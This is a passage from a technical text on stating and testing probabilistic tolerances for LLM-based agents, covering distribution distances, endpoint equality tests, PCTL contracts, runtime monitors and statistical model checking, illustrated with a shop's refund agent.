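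Foxtrot uses ε only inside proofs, and the refinement it establishes is exact. For example, Li and colleagues prove that two threads drawing a 3-bit and a 5-bit number can replace a single draw of an 8-bit number. A computer has checked all their proofs. The programs draw integers uniformly, so their probabilities are known exactly, unlike those of a model call. A proof of this kind could cover an agent's control code, but somebody would have to supply the ε for each model call from other evidence.

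### Additive, multiplicative and entropy tolerances

A bound on total variation distance is an additive tolerance, so it gives almost no protection against rare failures. Suppose the reference pays the wrong customer once in a million runs. An agent within 0.01 of it in total variation could do so about once in a hundred runs, or 10,000 times as often.

A multiplicative tolerance instead limits the ratio of the two probabilities. Its best-known use is differential privacy, which Hsu describes as requiring two similar inputs, such as a database with and without one person's record, to yield similar output distributions. In the standard form, no event may be more than e^ε times as likely under one input as under the other. With a limit of 2, a failure probability of one in a million can rise to at most two in a million.

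Relative entropy is the average, over the agent's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output is under the agent than under the reference. Here are all three measures for version B against version A:

| Tolerance | Calculation | B against A | Highest rate it permits for a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Largest difference for any event | 0.020 | About 1 in 50 |
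| Relative entropy | Σ B(x) ln(B(x)/A(x)) | 0.0099 | About 1 in 640 |
| Multiplicative | Largest ratio B(x)/A(x) | 4 | 4 in a million |

The largest ratio comes from denials, which rise from 0.003 to 0.012. In the additive measure, this increase of 0.009 counts for less than the fall of 0.020 in full refunds. The last column applies when a specification permits exactly the distance in the third column and nothing else is known about the agent.

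Relative entropy also measures how quickly an observer can tell from the outputs which version is running. If it is version B, each output adds 0.0099 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of B, so it takes about 465 outputs to go from even odds to 100 to 1.

A multiplicative tolerance is usually too strict for whole texts. If the reference gives a sentence zero probability, the agent may never produce it. Software that cuts off improbable tokens creates many such zeros, so an agent without the cutoff would fail against a reference that has one, even if customers received almost the same answers. The ratios for individual tokens also multiply, so small differences can exceed the tolerance over a long answer. Privacy researchers often soften the rule by adding a small constant, δ, to the permitted probability. This brings back the original problem, because the rule then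 permits any failure rarer than δ.

A multiplicative tolerance seems most useful for a short list of serious events, such as paying the wrong person or exceeding the order's price, with an additive tolerance for everything else. Showing that an agent meets the multiplicative tolerance would still require a lot of testing, because seeing a one-in-a-million event even a few times takes millions of ordinary runs.

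### Observers with limited resources

Cryptographers work with systems that are far apart in total variation but indistinguishable in practice. A pseudorandom generator that expands a 128-bit key into a million bits can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and truly random bits is almost 1. But if the generator is secure, no program that finishes in a feasible time can tell the two apart much better than by guessing.

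In 2006, Ran Canetti, Nancy Lynch, Roberto Segala and colleagues built this idea into a definition of approximate implementation for probabilistic automata. An observer, which they call an environment, interacts with a system and may output "accept". An implementation approximately implements a specification if, for every polynomial-time observer and every way of scheduling the implementation's steps, the specification's steps can be scheduled so that the observer's probability of accepting differs by only a negligible amount. "Polynomial" and "negligible" are relative to a security parameter such as key length. Segala and Andrea Turrini later defined a corresponding simulation relation, which lets a prover compare two systems step by step as long as the mismatch is negligible over runs of polynomial length.

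Foxtrot also has observers, which are the well-typed programs that can surround the two programs being compared. Li and colleagues say that one program refines another if no observer is more likely to terminate with the first inside it than with the second. Observers have no limit on their running time, so they can exploit differences that no practical test would find.

For an agent's text, the observer could be the payment system, the next model call, the customer, or another language model used to tell the agent's outputs from the reference's. Each observer has its own measure of the distance between two agents, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any verdict that observer can reach. The distance between versions A and B is 0.020 for a payment system that registers only whether a full refund was approved, and 0.012 for an auditor who registers only whether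 the output was acceptable.

The cryptographic definition only partly applies to agents. A cryptographer can make a claim about every feasible observer by assuming that some mathematical problem is hard, but nobody has a comparable argument for the outputs of language models. An agent also has no security parameter that its developer can raise until the difference becomes negligible. Anyone who claims that two agents are indistinguishable therefore has to specify the observers, because a stronger judge might later distinguish agents that today's judge cannot.

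### Sample sizes for unrestricted comparison

Statisticians know how many samples it takes to compare two unknown distributions when the observer is unlimited. Suppose there are k possible outputs, and the test must tell equal distributions from ones at least ε apart in total variation. Siu-On Chan, Ilias Diakonikolas, Paul Valiant and Gregory Valiant proved in 2014 that the number of samples needed is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

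k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and √k / ε².

The "decide" call has four outputs. For ε = 0.02, the second expression is larger and equals 5,000, so a shop could run the test. With a million possible outputs, the test would need a few million samples.

This is far from feasible for free text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts m × V^L possible pairs of prompt and completion, where m is the number of prompts, V the vocabulary size and L the maximum completion length in tokens. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens. With 25 prompts and completions of up to 50 tokens, the number of pairs, k, is about 10²⁵⁷, and the first expression exceeds 10¹⁷¹ even before dividing by the power of ε.

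These sample sizes are for the worst case. Gao and colleagues expect the real problem to be easier, since language models typically give most of the probability at each position to a few tokens. But a test that counts only identical completions still needs some repeats, and Gao and colleagues point out that a small sample may contain none.

These formulas don't cover approximate specifications, which are harder to test. The test above distinguishes "equal" from "at least ε apart", while a specification with a tolerance must accept agents that differ slightly from the reference and reject those that differ more. In the worst case, this takes roughly k / log k samples, which is nearly proportional to k.

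### Testing whether an API serves the same model

Gao and colleagues handle the large space of possible texts by limiting which differences the observer can detect. They test whether a commercial endpoint, a service that runs a model for paying users, has the same output distribution as the published model. The test collects completions from both and counts the positions at which each pair of completions has the same token. If completions from the same source agree more with each other than with those from the other source, the distributions probably differ. The test statistic is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of chosen features under two distributions. The tester can shuffle the source labels many times and recompute the statistic to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

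In simulations, they used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a Wikipedia passage. With ten completions per prompt from each source and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%. The alterations were watermarks and several kinds of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Power was much lower against the mildest quantization, a 16-bit format. The test also had more than a 50% chance of detecting a single pass of extra training on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia.

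They then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Such a distance does not show whether the altered model is worse. On programming problems, the distance between two versions of a model explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs were far apart because both versions did badly in different ways. For example, one provider's Llama 3.1 8B gave incorrect code, while a quantized copy of the same model gave nonsense. The restriction on the observer also makes some differences undetectable with any number of samples, because two different distributions can have the same average agreement at every position.

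*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported less favourable results for the same test. The test's power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, which is the power of a test that rejects at random with a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper also reports large distances between samples of what was supposedly the same model, even from a reputable provider. The two evaluations may differ in prompts or settings, but a shop could not safely assume that the test would detect quantization on the shop's own prompts.

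*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, the rank-based uniformity test, for auditors who can run the reference model themselves. For each prompt, the auditor takes one completion from the endpoint and typically 100 from the reference, and scores each by how highly the reference model ranks its tokens. If the two distributions are equal, the endpoint's score should be equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference scores. *DiFR* contrasts both tests with checks in which the two systems share a sampling seed.

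An engineer can couple two systems by running them with the same seed. By the theorem that Barthe and colleagues restate, the rate at which their outputs differ is an upper bound on their total variation distance, and the number of runs needed to estimate that rate does not depend on k. If two versions give the same tool action in 300 independent coupled runs on one request, their distance on that request is below 1% with 95% confidence. Both systems must accept seeds and use them in the same way. For long text, the bound would be too loose to use, because tiny numerical differences can make half of all answers diverge somewhere.

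### Tool choices and behavioural fingerprints

Tool actions have far fewer possible outcomes than text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies the model behind an endpoint only by which tools it picks. Each of the 20 test situations combines a neutral request with several equivalent tools, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. The researchers repeat each situation 50 times per endpoint, record how often the model chooses each tool, and add up the squared differences between these frequencies and the reference's. As before, shuffling the source labels gives the threshold.

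With these 1,000 queries per endpoint, the test separated all 630 pairs formed from 36 models and never rejected a model compared with itself. The share of pairs it separated depended on the number of queries as follows:

| Test situations | 5 samples each | 10 samples each | 25 samples each | 50 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.7% | 66.7% | 92.7% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 60.5% | 91.9% | 98.9% | 99.8% |
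| 20 | 65.6% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |

Different models are easy to tell apart because their preferences differ greatly. Wang and colleagues also tested an endpoint that served GPT-4o for some requests and the cheaper GPT-4o mini for the rest. The test detected the substitution when GPT-4o served 40% of requests, but not when it served 50%.

The same experiments show that what counts as a difference depends on the observer. Providers sometimes add hidden instructions to a user's request. Wang and colleagues added a blank, short or long system message to each of five models whose weights they left unchanged. Their test reported a different model in 1 of the 15 cases, and Gao and colleagues' test did so in 10. These are all false alarms for someone checking which model is running, but they may be correct detections for someone deciding whether to accept an agent. The agent includes its prompt,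 and a new system message may have changed the distribution of its replies.

Bhardwaj widens the observer from one tool choice to a whole run, using what he calls a behavioural fingerprint. This reduces each run to 14 numbers, covering such things as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors, and what it cost. Hotelling's test, a standard method for comparing averages of several quantities at once, then compares two versions of the agent. Bhardwaj's formula for the number of runs is

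n = (d + 1)(z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / Δ² + (d + 1)/2,

where d is the number of independent directions in which the fingerprints mostly vary, Δ is the distance between the two averages in units of their natural spread, and the z terms are normal quantiles for the permitted rates of false alarms and misses. With d = 5, a 5% rate of false alarms, a 10% rate of misses and Δ = 1, this gives 55 runs. Halving Δ raises it to 209. The size of the text space does not appear in the formula.

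The experimental support for fingerprints is weak. Bhardwaj reports that they had a detection power of 86% with about 20 runs, while pass/fail testing had none. Elsewhere, the paper gives the 86% figure as 79%. But he did not introduce any regression into the agents, and every agent passed every run, so there were no failures for pass/fail testing to detect. If the agents had not changed, the 86% would be a false-alarm rate. An experiment with deliberately damaged agents and unchanged controls would settle whether the method works. Bhardwaj says that tests on damaged agents are in preparation.

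### From equality to a stated tolerance

All of these tests check whether two distributions are equal, which makes them awkward acceptance criteria. They may fail to reject an unacceptably different agent when the sample is small, and they will reject almost any agent when it is very large, because no two real systems have exactly equal probabilities. A specification with a tolerance needs an upper limit on the difference instead.

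Such a limit is affordable if the observers are a fixed list of yes/no questions about a run, such as "Did the agent approve a refund?" or "Did it promise money before the return arrived?" Suppose the shop wants to know, for every question on the list, how much the probability of "yes" differs between agent and reference, to within 0.02 and with 95% confidence for the list as a whole. A standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that n runs of each system are enough if

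n ≥ ln(2m / 0.05) / 0.02²,

where m is the number of questions. One question takes about 9,200 runs, a hundred take about 20,700, and a million take about 43,800. The same runs serve every question, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of m.

The shop has to write the questions before it looks at the runs, and each question needs a correct answer for every run. The result also gives no information about behaviour that no question covers. But many of the questions no longer need the reference. "The agent denies at most 1% of valid claims for damaged goods" is a requirement on one system, and the shop can state it without deciding how often an ideal agent would approve claims or what words it would use.

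## Tolerances stated as probabilities of behaviour

Without a full reference, a shop can still name a kind of behaviour and limit its probability. The standard notation for such limits is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson introduced in 1994. In PCTL, "the agent pays without a matching order with probability at most 0.01" becomes

P≤0.01 [ F (paid ∧ ¬matched) ]

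From the inside out, the symbols have these meanings:

- *paid* and *matched* are labels that are true or false in each state. Here *paid* means that the payment system has executed a payment, and *matched* means that the database holds an order by that customer for at least that amount.
- ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
- F means "eventually". A run satisfies F φ if φ is true in at least one of its states.
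- P≤0.01 means that, starting from the current state, the runs that satisfy the bracket have a total probability of at most 0.01.

An equivalent formula uses G, "always": P≥0.99 [ G ¬(paid ∧ ¬matched) ].

A PCTL formula is true or false of a state, so an agent can satisfy it at the start of a case and violate it later. Suppose that on an open case the agent pays against a matching order with probability 0.900, pays without one with probability 0.004, asks the customer for an order number with probability 0.080, and otherwise passes the case to a person. After asking, it returns to the open case with probability 0.75, pays without a match with probability 0.02, and otherwise passes the case on. Let x and y be the probabilities of ever making an unmatched payment from these two states. Then

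x = 0.004 + 0.08y and y = 0.02 + 0.75x.

A model checker, a program that computes such probabilities from a description of the system, solves these equations to get x = 0.60% and y = 2.45%. The formula holds for the open case but not for the state after the question. If the customer's messages have no assigned probabilities, the limit has to hold for every possible sequence of messages.

### The parts of a tolerance clause

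In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), an agent's contract consists of its context and preconditions, input domain, acceptable outcomes, shared limits, and a procedure for grading a run. These parts determine whether a single run passes. A tolerance clause must also state how often runs may fail, and several choices affect what that number means.

The choice of event matters because an agent that never pays anybody satisfies the formula above. A limit on a bad event therefore needs to be paired with a minimum probability of a good one, such as P≥0.90 [ F resolved ]. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it shows that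 an agent can look much better when a clause counts actions instead of tasks.

Labels can also come from detectors that make mistakes. Suppose a leak of customer data gets through only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 1% of leaks. Both miss one leak in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but one in 100 if they always miss the same leaks. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability of a violation that hold however the detectors' errors are correlated.

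A tolerance can be set per call, per task or per day. At 100,000 tasks a day, a tolerance of 1% per task allows an expected 1,000 failures a day. If the shop wanted at most a 1% chance of any failure in a day, the failure probability per task would have to be about one in ten million or less, assuming independent failures. A tolerance of 1% per call is looser than 1% per task, since an agent that makes four calls per task could fail in up to 4% of tasks.

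An agent's average failure rate can be low even when it often fails on one kind of input. If 0.5% of messages are attempts at fraud and half of them succeed, fraud adds only 0.25 percentage points to the overall failure rate, well within a 1% tolerance. A limit on the failure rate for the worst input would rule this out, but nobody can test every possible message. Separate limits for a few named groups, such as damaged goods, late deliveries and suspected fraud, seem a workable compromise.

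A clause may also assume something about the agent's surroundings, as the care robot's contract does. An example in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) limits refunds to the authorized amount, provided that a policy service supplies valid authorization information. Such an assumption changes which runs count towards the failure rate. Suppose the order database is down in 200 of 10,000 runs, and the agent makes unmatched payments in 60 of those and in 49 of the other 9,800. The shop loses the same money whether or not the clause assumes a working database, but the failure rate is 0.5% with the assumption and 1.09% without it.

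The horizon is how long the clause applies. F has no time limit, whereas F≤20 covers only the next 20 steps. Without a time limit, an agent with a fixed chance of a breach at every step is certain to breach eventually, like the crashing agent in the previous section. Even over a limited horizon, the chance of a breach grows quickly with the number of steps. Bhardwaj calculates in *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) that an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step gets through 100 independent steps without a breach only 36.6% of the time.

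Evidence is also specific to the system tested. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, require a reliability certificate to name its assumptions, the task mix, the model versions and how the agents are connected, and they limit the certificate to those conditions.

The shop's complete clause might read: "While the order database is available, the probability that version 7 of the agent makes a payment without a matching order in the first 20 steps of a task is at most 0.01 for each of the three listed kinds of request. Such a payment counts even if the agent later reverses it."

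### Breaches that the agent can repair

The last words of that clause matter because some breaches are easier to undo than others. A rude message can be followed by an apology, but money sent to a stranger may be gone. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* divides constraints into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break briefly. Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the shares of hard and soft constraints that the agent meets at step t. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of T steps if, given that the preconditions hold at the start,

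Pr[ C_hard(t) = 1 for every t from 0 to T ] ≥ p

and

The tolerance requires that, with probability at least p, whenever C_soft(t) is below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps and no later than step T: Pr[ for every t with C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, there is a t′ from t to min(t + k, T) with C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ ] ≥ p.

Here p is the minimum probability, δ is the share of soft constraints the agent may break without it counting as a lapse, and k is the number of steps allowed for recovery. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical agents and says 0.90 may be enough for advisory ones.

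Consider one run of a refund agent with two hard constraints and five soft ones, such as a polite tone and citing the policy rule. Let δ = 0.2, k = 2 and T = 7.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraints met (of 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Soft constraints met (of 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The run meets the hard condition. Step 1 is not a lapse, because 4/5 equals 1 − δ. Steps 2 and 3 are lapses, but the agent recovers at step 4, within two steps of each. Step 7 is also a lapse, and the session ends before the agent can recover, so the run fails the soft condition. It counts as one success towards the first probability and one failure towards the second.

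The soft condition limits the length of each lapse but not the number of lapses. With k = 2, the agent could lapse in two of every three messages and still pass, if the last message complies. With δ = 0.2 and five constraints, it could also break the same constraint at every step and still pass.

Bhardwaj gives a PCTL counterpart for each condition:

P≥p [ G (C_hard = 1) ]

P≥p [ G (C_soft < 1 − δ ⇒ F≤k (C_soft ≥ 1 − δ)) ]

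The second formula is not strictly PCTL, which requires a P directly before every F or G. A model checker can still check it if the state includes a countdown. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses such a countdown for traffic rules. When a car approaches a stop line at a yellow light, the countdown starts at 100 steps, or ten seconds. If the countdown runs out before the car has stopped, the system enters a permanent "violation" state, so the rule becomes "never reach that state".

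Recovery makes a tolerance much easier to meet. In the 100-step example, if the agent repairs 95% of its breaches in time, it has at least a 95% chance of finishing the session with no unrepaired breach. The chance of having no breach at all is still 36.6%, so 63% of sessions contain one, although Bhardwaj describes recovery as turning a 36.6% probability of compliance into a 95% guarantee. Under the same assumptions, the exact probability of no unrepaired breach still decays exponentially, as 0.9995^T, and is 95.1% after 100 steps and 36.8% after 2,000. Bhardwaj describes the decay as linear, but the linear expression, 1 − 0.0005T, is only a lower bound on this probability.

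*Agent Behavioral Contracts* reports hard-constraint compliance of 88–100% in tests covering 1,980 sessions and seven models. Comparing these figures with p requires knowing their unit, because p applies to whole sessions. An agent that complies at 99% of steps could still breach a constraint in most 100-step sessions. The lowest figure, 88%, is below even the 0.90 suggested for advisory agents. This is true whether it counts constraints, steps or sessions, because when sessions are of equal length, the share without any breach cannot exceed the average compliance.

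Other works give the same three symbols different meanings. Bensalem and colleagues describe 1 − δ as a confidence, so δ describes the evidence instead of a tolerance on the agent. In *AgentAssay*, Bhardwaj uses k for a number of consecutive observations, p for the success rate measured over them, and δ for a limit on a drift score. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against a stricter version in which the soft score must stay within δ of 1 at every step, with no chance to recover. A specification that cites "(0.95, 0.1, 3)-satisfaction" therefore has to include the formulas.

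### Succeeding in every one of k runs

Agent benchmarks often use another probability, pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of the same task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) quotes 2024 results for GPT-4o on the retail tasks of τ-bench. The model succeeded in 61% of single runs, but its pass^8 was 25%.

If every run were an independent trial with a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or 1.9%. The measured 25% can be so much higher because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, an agent that always succeeds on a quarter of the tasks and succeeds 48% of the time on the rest would produce both the 61% and the 25%. Khanal and colleagues ran ten models three times on each of 396 tasks and also found systematic departures from independent, identical trials. Testers therefore have to measure pass^k instead of calculating it from the single-run rate.

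A shop handles each claim once, so its expected number of failures depends on the single-run success rate. Pass^k, the probability that all k runs of a task succeed, shows whether failures are concentrated on particular tasks. If the single-run rate and pass^8 were both 61%, the agent would always fail on the same 39% of tasks, and the shop could send those to people. For a single task, requiring pass^8 ≥ 0.90 means requiring a success rate of at least 98.7% per run, if the runs are independent.

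### Checking the likely continuations of a prompt

If the tester can read a language model's token probabilities, a model checker can calculate the probability of some behaviours without sampling. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes a tool that builds a tree of continuations from a prompt. At each point, the tool adds the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has added k tokens. It directs the remaining probability to a dead-end state. A scoring program labels every piece of text in the tree, for example by counting male and female terms, and the model checker Storm evaluates a PCTL query.

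For the prompt "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and up to 15 tokens per step, the calculated probability that Mistral-7B's next five tokens would lean male was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for female. The tree for the male case had 255,085 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, the calculated probability that the next five tokens would closely match the novel was 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B.

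These results are lower bounds because of the dead-end states. With α = 0.8, five steps can discard up to 67% of the probability, or more if the 15-token cap is reached before 80% is covered. A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a tolerance, but not that it stays within one. Mistral-7B would therefore fail a 1% limit on male-leaning text, where the result is 3.65%, but the 0.30% for female-leaning text doesn't establish that it would pass the same limit there. To confirm a 1% limit, the tree would have to keep about 99.8% of the probability at each step over five tokens, and about 99.995% for a 200-token reply. In a smaller, two-token test on Gemma-2B, raising the cap from 9 tokens per step to 32,000 increased the tree from 499 states to 9,637 and the result from 0.4% to 0.5%.

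Gemma-7B and BERT had zero probability of producing gendered text of either kind, but Gross and colleagues note that neither produced useful output for that prompt. Such a model would satisfy any limit on gendered text, just as the agent that never pays satisfies the limit on unmatched payments.

### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

An agent that makes many calls has far too many possible texts for such a tree. ProbGuard instead describes each moment of a run by the answers to a few yes/no questions that an expert has chosen. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard builds a Markov chain by counting how often one state follows another in recorded runs, and a model checker computes the probability of staying safe from each state.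 If this probability falls below a threshold θ during a new run, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
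| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting cuts unsafe runs by 94%, but at least 87% of its runs are safe but incomplete. Warnings look much better, since they prevent about two thirds of unsafe runs and keep four fifths of the completed tasks. These rates were measured, and nobody had set an acceptable rate beforehand. With θ at 0.9, 14.07% of runs were unsafe. This setting does not limit unsafe runs to 10%, because θ only determines when the software intervenes, and the agent may ignore a warning.

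The learned probabilities are also rough. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs per task, but by their own analysis it takes between 530 and about 100,000 to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Even an error of 0.1 is too large for a 1% tolerance. With so few runs, an assumption built into the software can decide the outcome. ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible, so that none has an estimated probability of zero. Suppose a state has three possible successors, one of them unsafe, and the agent has visited the state five times without moving to the unsafe one. The estimated probability of that move is (0 + 1)/(5 + 3), or 12.5%, which is enough to trigger an intervention at θ = 0.9.

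In a second test, on a driving system that does not use a language model, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead at a threshold of θ = 0.7, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned at most 15.84 seconds ahead.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a similar monitor that keeps updating its model while the agent works. The learned model is a Markov decision process in which the agent's tool choices are actions and the tools' results are random. Storm then evaluates PCTL queries on this model. Koohestani applies the monitor to RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, but reports no measurements of how accurate the predictions are. One of the proposed queries, Pmax=?, gives the maximum probability of a successful fix. This is the success rate of an agent that always picks the best tool, so a real agent, which samples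 its choices, could do considerably worse.

### History that the chosen states leave out

Both monitors depend on states that people define by hand, and a Markov chain assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption can fail. Suppose that in 10% of runs the refund agent has copied a wrong order number into its context, and each database lookup then fails with probability 0.9. In the other runs, each lookup fails with probability 0.02. If the agent tries up to three times, all three attempts fail in 7.3% of runs.

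A chain with a single "lookup" state misses this. Across all attempts, 22% of lookups fail, so the chain predicts three failures in a row in 0.22³, or about 1.1%, of runs. If the tolerance is 2%, the chain meets it even though the agent does not. Recording more runs would only make the 22% estimate more precise. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover errors caused by a poor choice of states.

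Adding the number of earlier failures to the state easily fixes this example. The three failure rates are then 10.8%, 75% and 90%, and their product is the correct 7.3%. The hard part is knowing which piece of history to add. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) describes a way to automate that choice. The method starts with a few coarse states and looks for a counterexample, a part of the model that violates the property. If the counterexample is impossible in the real system, the method splits the states that made it appear possible and tries again.

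That method needs a complete description of the real system to check counterexamples against, and no such description exists for an agent built on a language model. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) is closer to the agent's situation because it works from logged runs. But it first reduces each logged state to answers to a set of yes/no questions, and a log cannot show the effect of something it does not record. The wrong order number appears in the agent's context, so a log of the full text would contain it, but someone or something would still have to notice that it mattered.

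For a tolerance on whole tasks, the shop can avoid the problem by running the agent many times and counting the runs that include an unmatched payment. This requires no states and no Markov assumption. A learned chain is more useful during a run, when there may still be time to stop the payment.

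## Deciding from sampled runs: statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses the number of good and bad runs to decide whether the probability of a good run meets a threshold. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed it in 2002, borrowing from acceptance sampling, in which factories check a few items to decide whether to ship a batch. In 2004, Thomas Hérault and co-authors published a version that estimates the probability itself.

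*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay, Delahaye and Bensalem, 2010) describes a procedure in which the tester runs the system n times and a monitoring program marks each run 1 if it satisfies the property φ and 0 if it does not. A statistical test then uses the marks to decide whether the probability p that a run satisfies φ is at least the threshold θ.

The tester only needs to run the system, and the number of runs required does not depend on how many states it has. But every run must reach a verdict in finite time, which is one reason to give a clause a horizon such as 20 steps. Legay and colleagues also exclude systems with choices that have no probabilities, so a shop has to fix the customers' messages or draw them from a stated distribution. The result then applies only to those messages or that distribution. The formulas also treat every mark as correct, although judges of agents make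 mistakes.

### Two error rates and a region of indifference

Suppose the shop wants its refund agent to resolve at least 85% of damaged-goods claims within 20 steps. A test can reject an agent that meets this requirement or accept one that does not. Let α be the highest permitted probability of wrongly rejecting, and β the highest permitted probability of wrongly accepting.

No test can keep both error probabilities small right up to the threshold. For a fixed number of runs, the chance of acceptance changes smoothly with p, so agents that succeed 84.9% and 85.1% of the time have almost the same chance. One 135-run test accepts them 43% and 45% of the time. Telling these two agents apart with 5% error rates would take about 345,000 runs. No number of runs is enough to separate an agent exactly on the threshold from every agent below it, because their success rates can be arbitrarily close.

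Testers therefore choose two rates, p₁ below the threshold and p₀ above it. The test must accept with probability at least 1 − α when p ≥ p₀, and reject with probability at least 1 − β when p ≤ p₁. The range between p₁ and p₀ is the indifference region, where either verdict is acceptable. In the refund agent example, p₁ is 0.80, p₀ is 0.90, and α and β are both 5%.

The region should include only resolution rates the shop would tolerate. Under this choice, the shop may well accept an agent that resolves 83% of claims. If 85% is a firm minimum, p₁ should be 0.85, and with p₀ still at 0.90, a fixed-size test then needs about 470 runs instead of 135.

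### Four procedures on one example

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest sample size. The chance that the observed pass rate lies above p by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²), and the same bound holds below p. Both ends of the indifference region are 0.05 from the threshold, so the shop needs

n ≥ ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 599.1,

or 600 runs, and accepts if at least 510 pass. The formula is wasteful here because it allows for the most variable case, a pass rate of one half.

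Exact binomial probabilities avoid that waste. If k of n independent runs pass, the Clopper-Pearson interval at 95% confidence runs from L to U, where

P(k or more passes | p = L) = 0.025 and P(k or fewer passes | p = U) = 0.025.

For 180 passes in 200 runs, the interval is 84.98% to 93.78%. Using the same binomial sums, the smallest fixed-size test for the example takes 135 runs and accepts if at least 116 pass. Legay and colleagues call this a single sampling plan, and Younes gave an algorithm for finding one.

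Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the tester stop early. After m runs with d passes, it computes

Λ = d ln(p₁/p₀) + (m − d) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)),

which measures how much better p₁ explains the results than p₀ does. The shop accepts when Λ falls to ln(β/(1 − α)) and rejects when it rises to ln((1 − β)/α). (In Legay and colleagues' text these two verdicts are the wrong way round.) In the example, each pass subtracts 0.118, each failure adds 0.693, and the limits are −2.944 and +2.944. The shop accepts after 25 straight passes or rejects after 5 straight failures, and each failure takes about six passes to offset.

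By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 72 runs on average if the agent's true rate is 90%, and about 60 if it is 80%. The average peaks at about 106 runs for a rate near 85.5%, and a single test can take much longer. The two error limits are also approximate. Legay and colleagues repeat an example from Younes with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, for which the theory guarantees only that the error rates are at most 0.222 and 0.125. The error rates in 10,000 simulated tests were lower, at 0.175 and 0.082.

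The fourth procedure is a betting test. Bhardwaj and colleagues imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before each run that it will pass. After R runs the gambler's wealth is

W = (1 + λ(y₁ − q)) × … × (1 + λ(y_R − q)),

where y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, q is the pass rate the shop wants to rule out, and λ, between 0 and 1/q, sets the size of the bet. If the chance of a pass never exceeds q, whatever happened in earlier runs, the gambler cannot expect to gain. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of such a gambler's wealth *ever* reaching 1/β is then at most β. The shop can therefore check after every run and stop whenever it likes.

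With q = 0.80 and λ = 0.625, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and a failure halves it. The shop accepts when the wealth reaches 20, which takes 26 runs if all of them pass and about 82 on average if the true pass rate is 90%. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that with this λ the wealth equals the likelihood ratio in Wald's test. The bet can only lead to acceptance, so a shop that also wants to reject needs a second bet, on failures.

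| Procedure | Runs in the example | Accept when |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 600 | at least 510 pass |
| Exact binomial | 135 | at least 116 pass |
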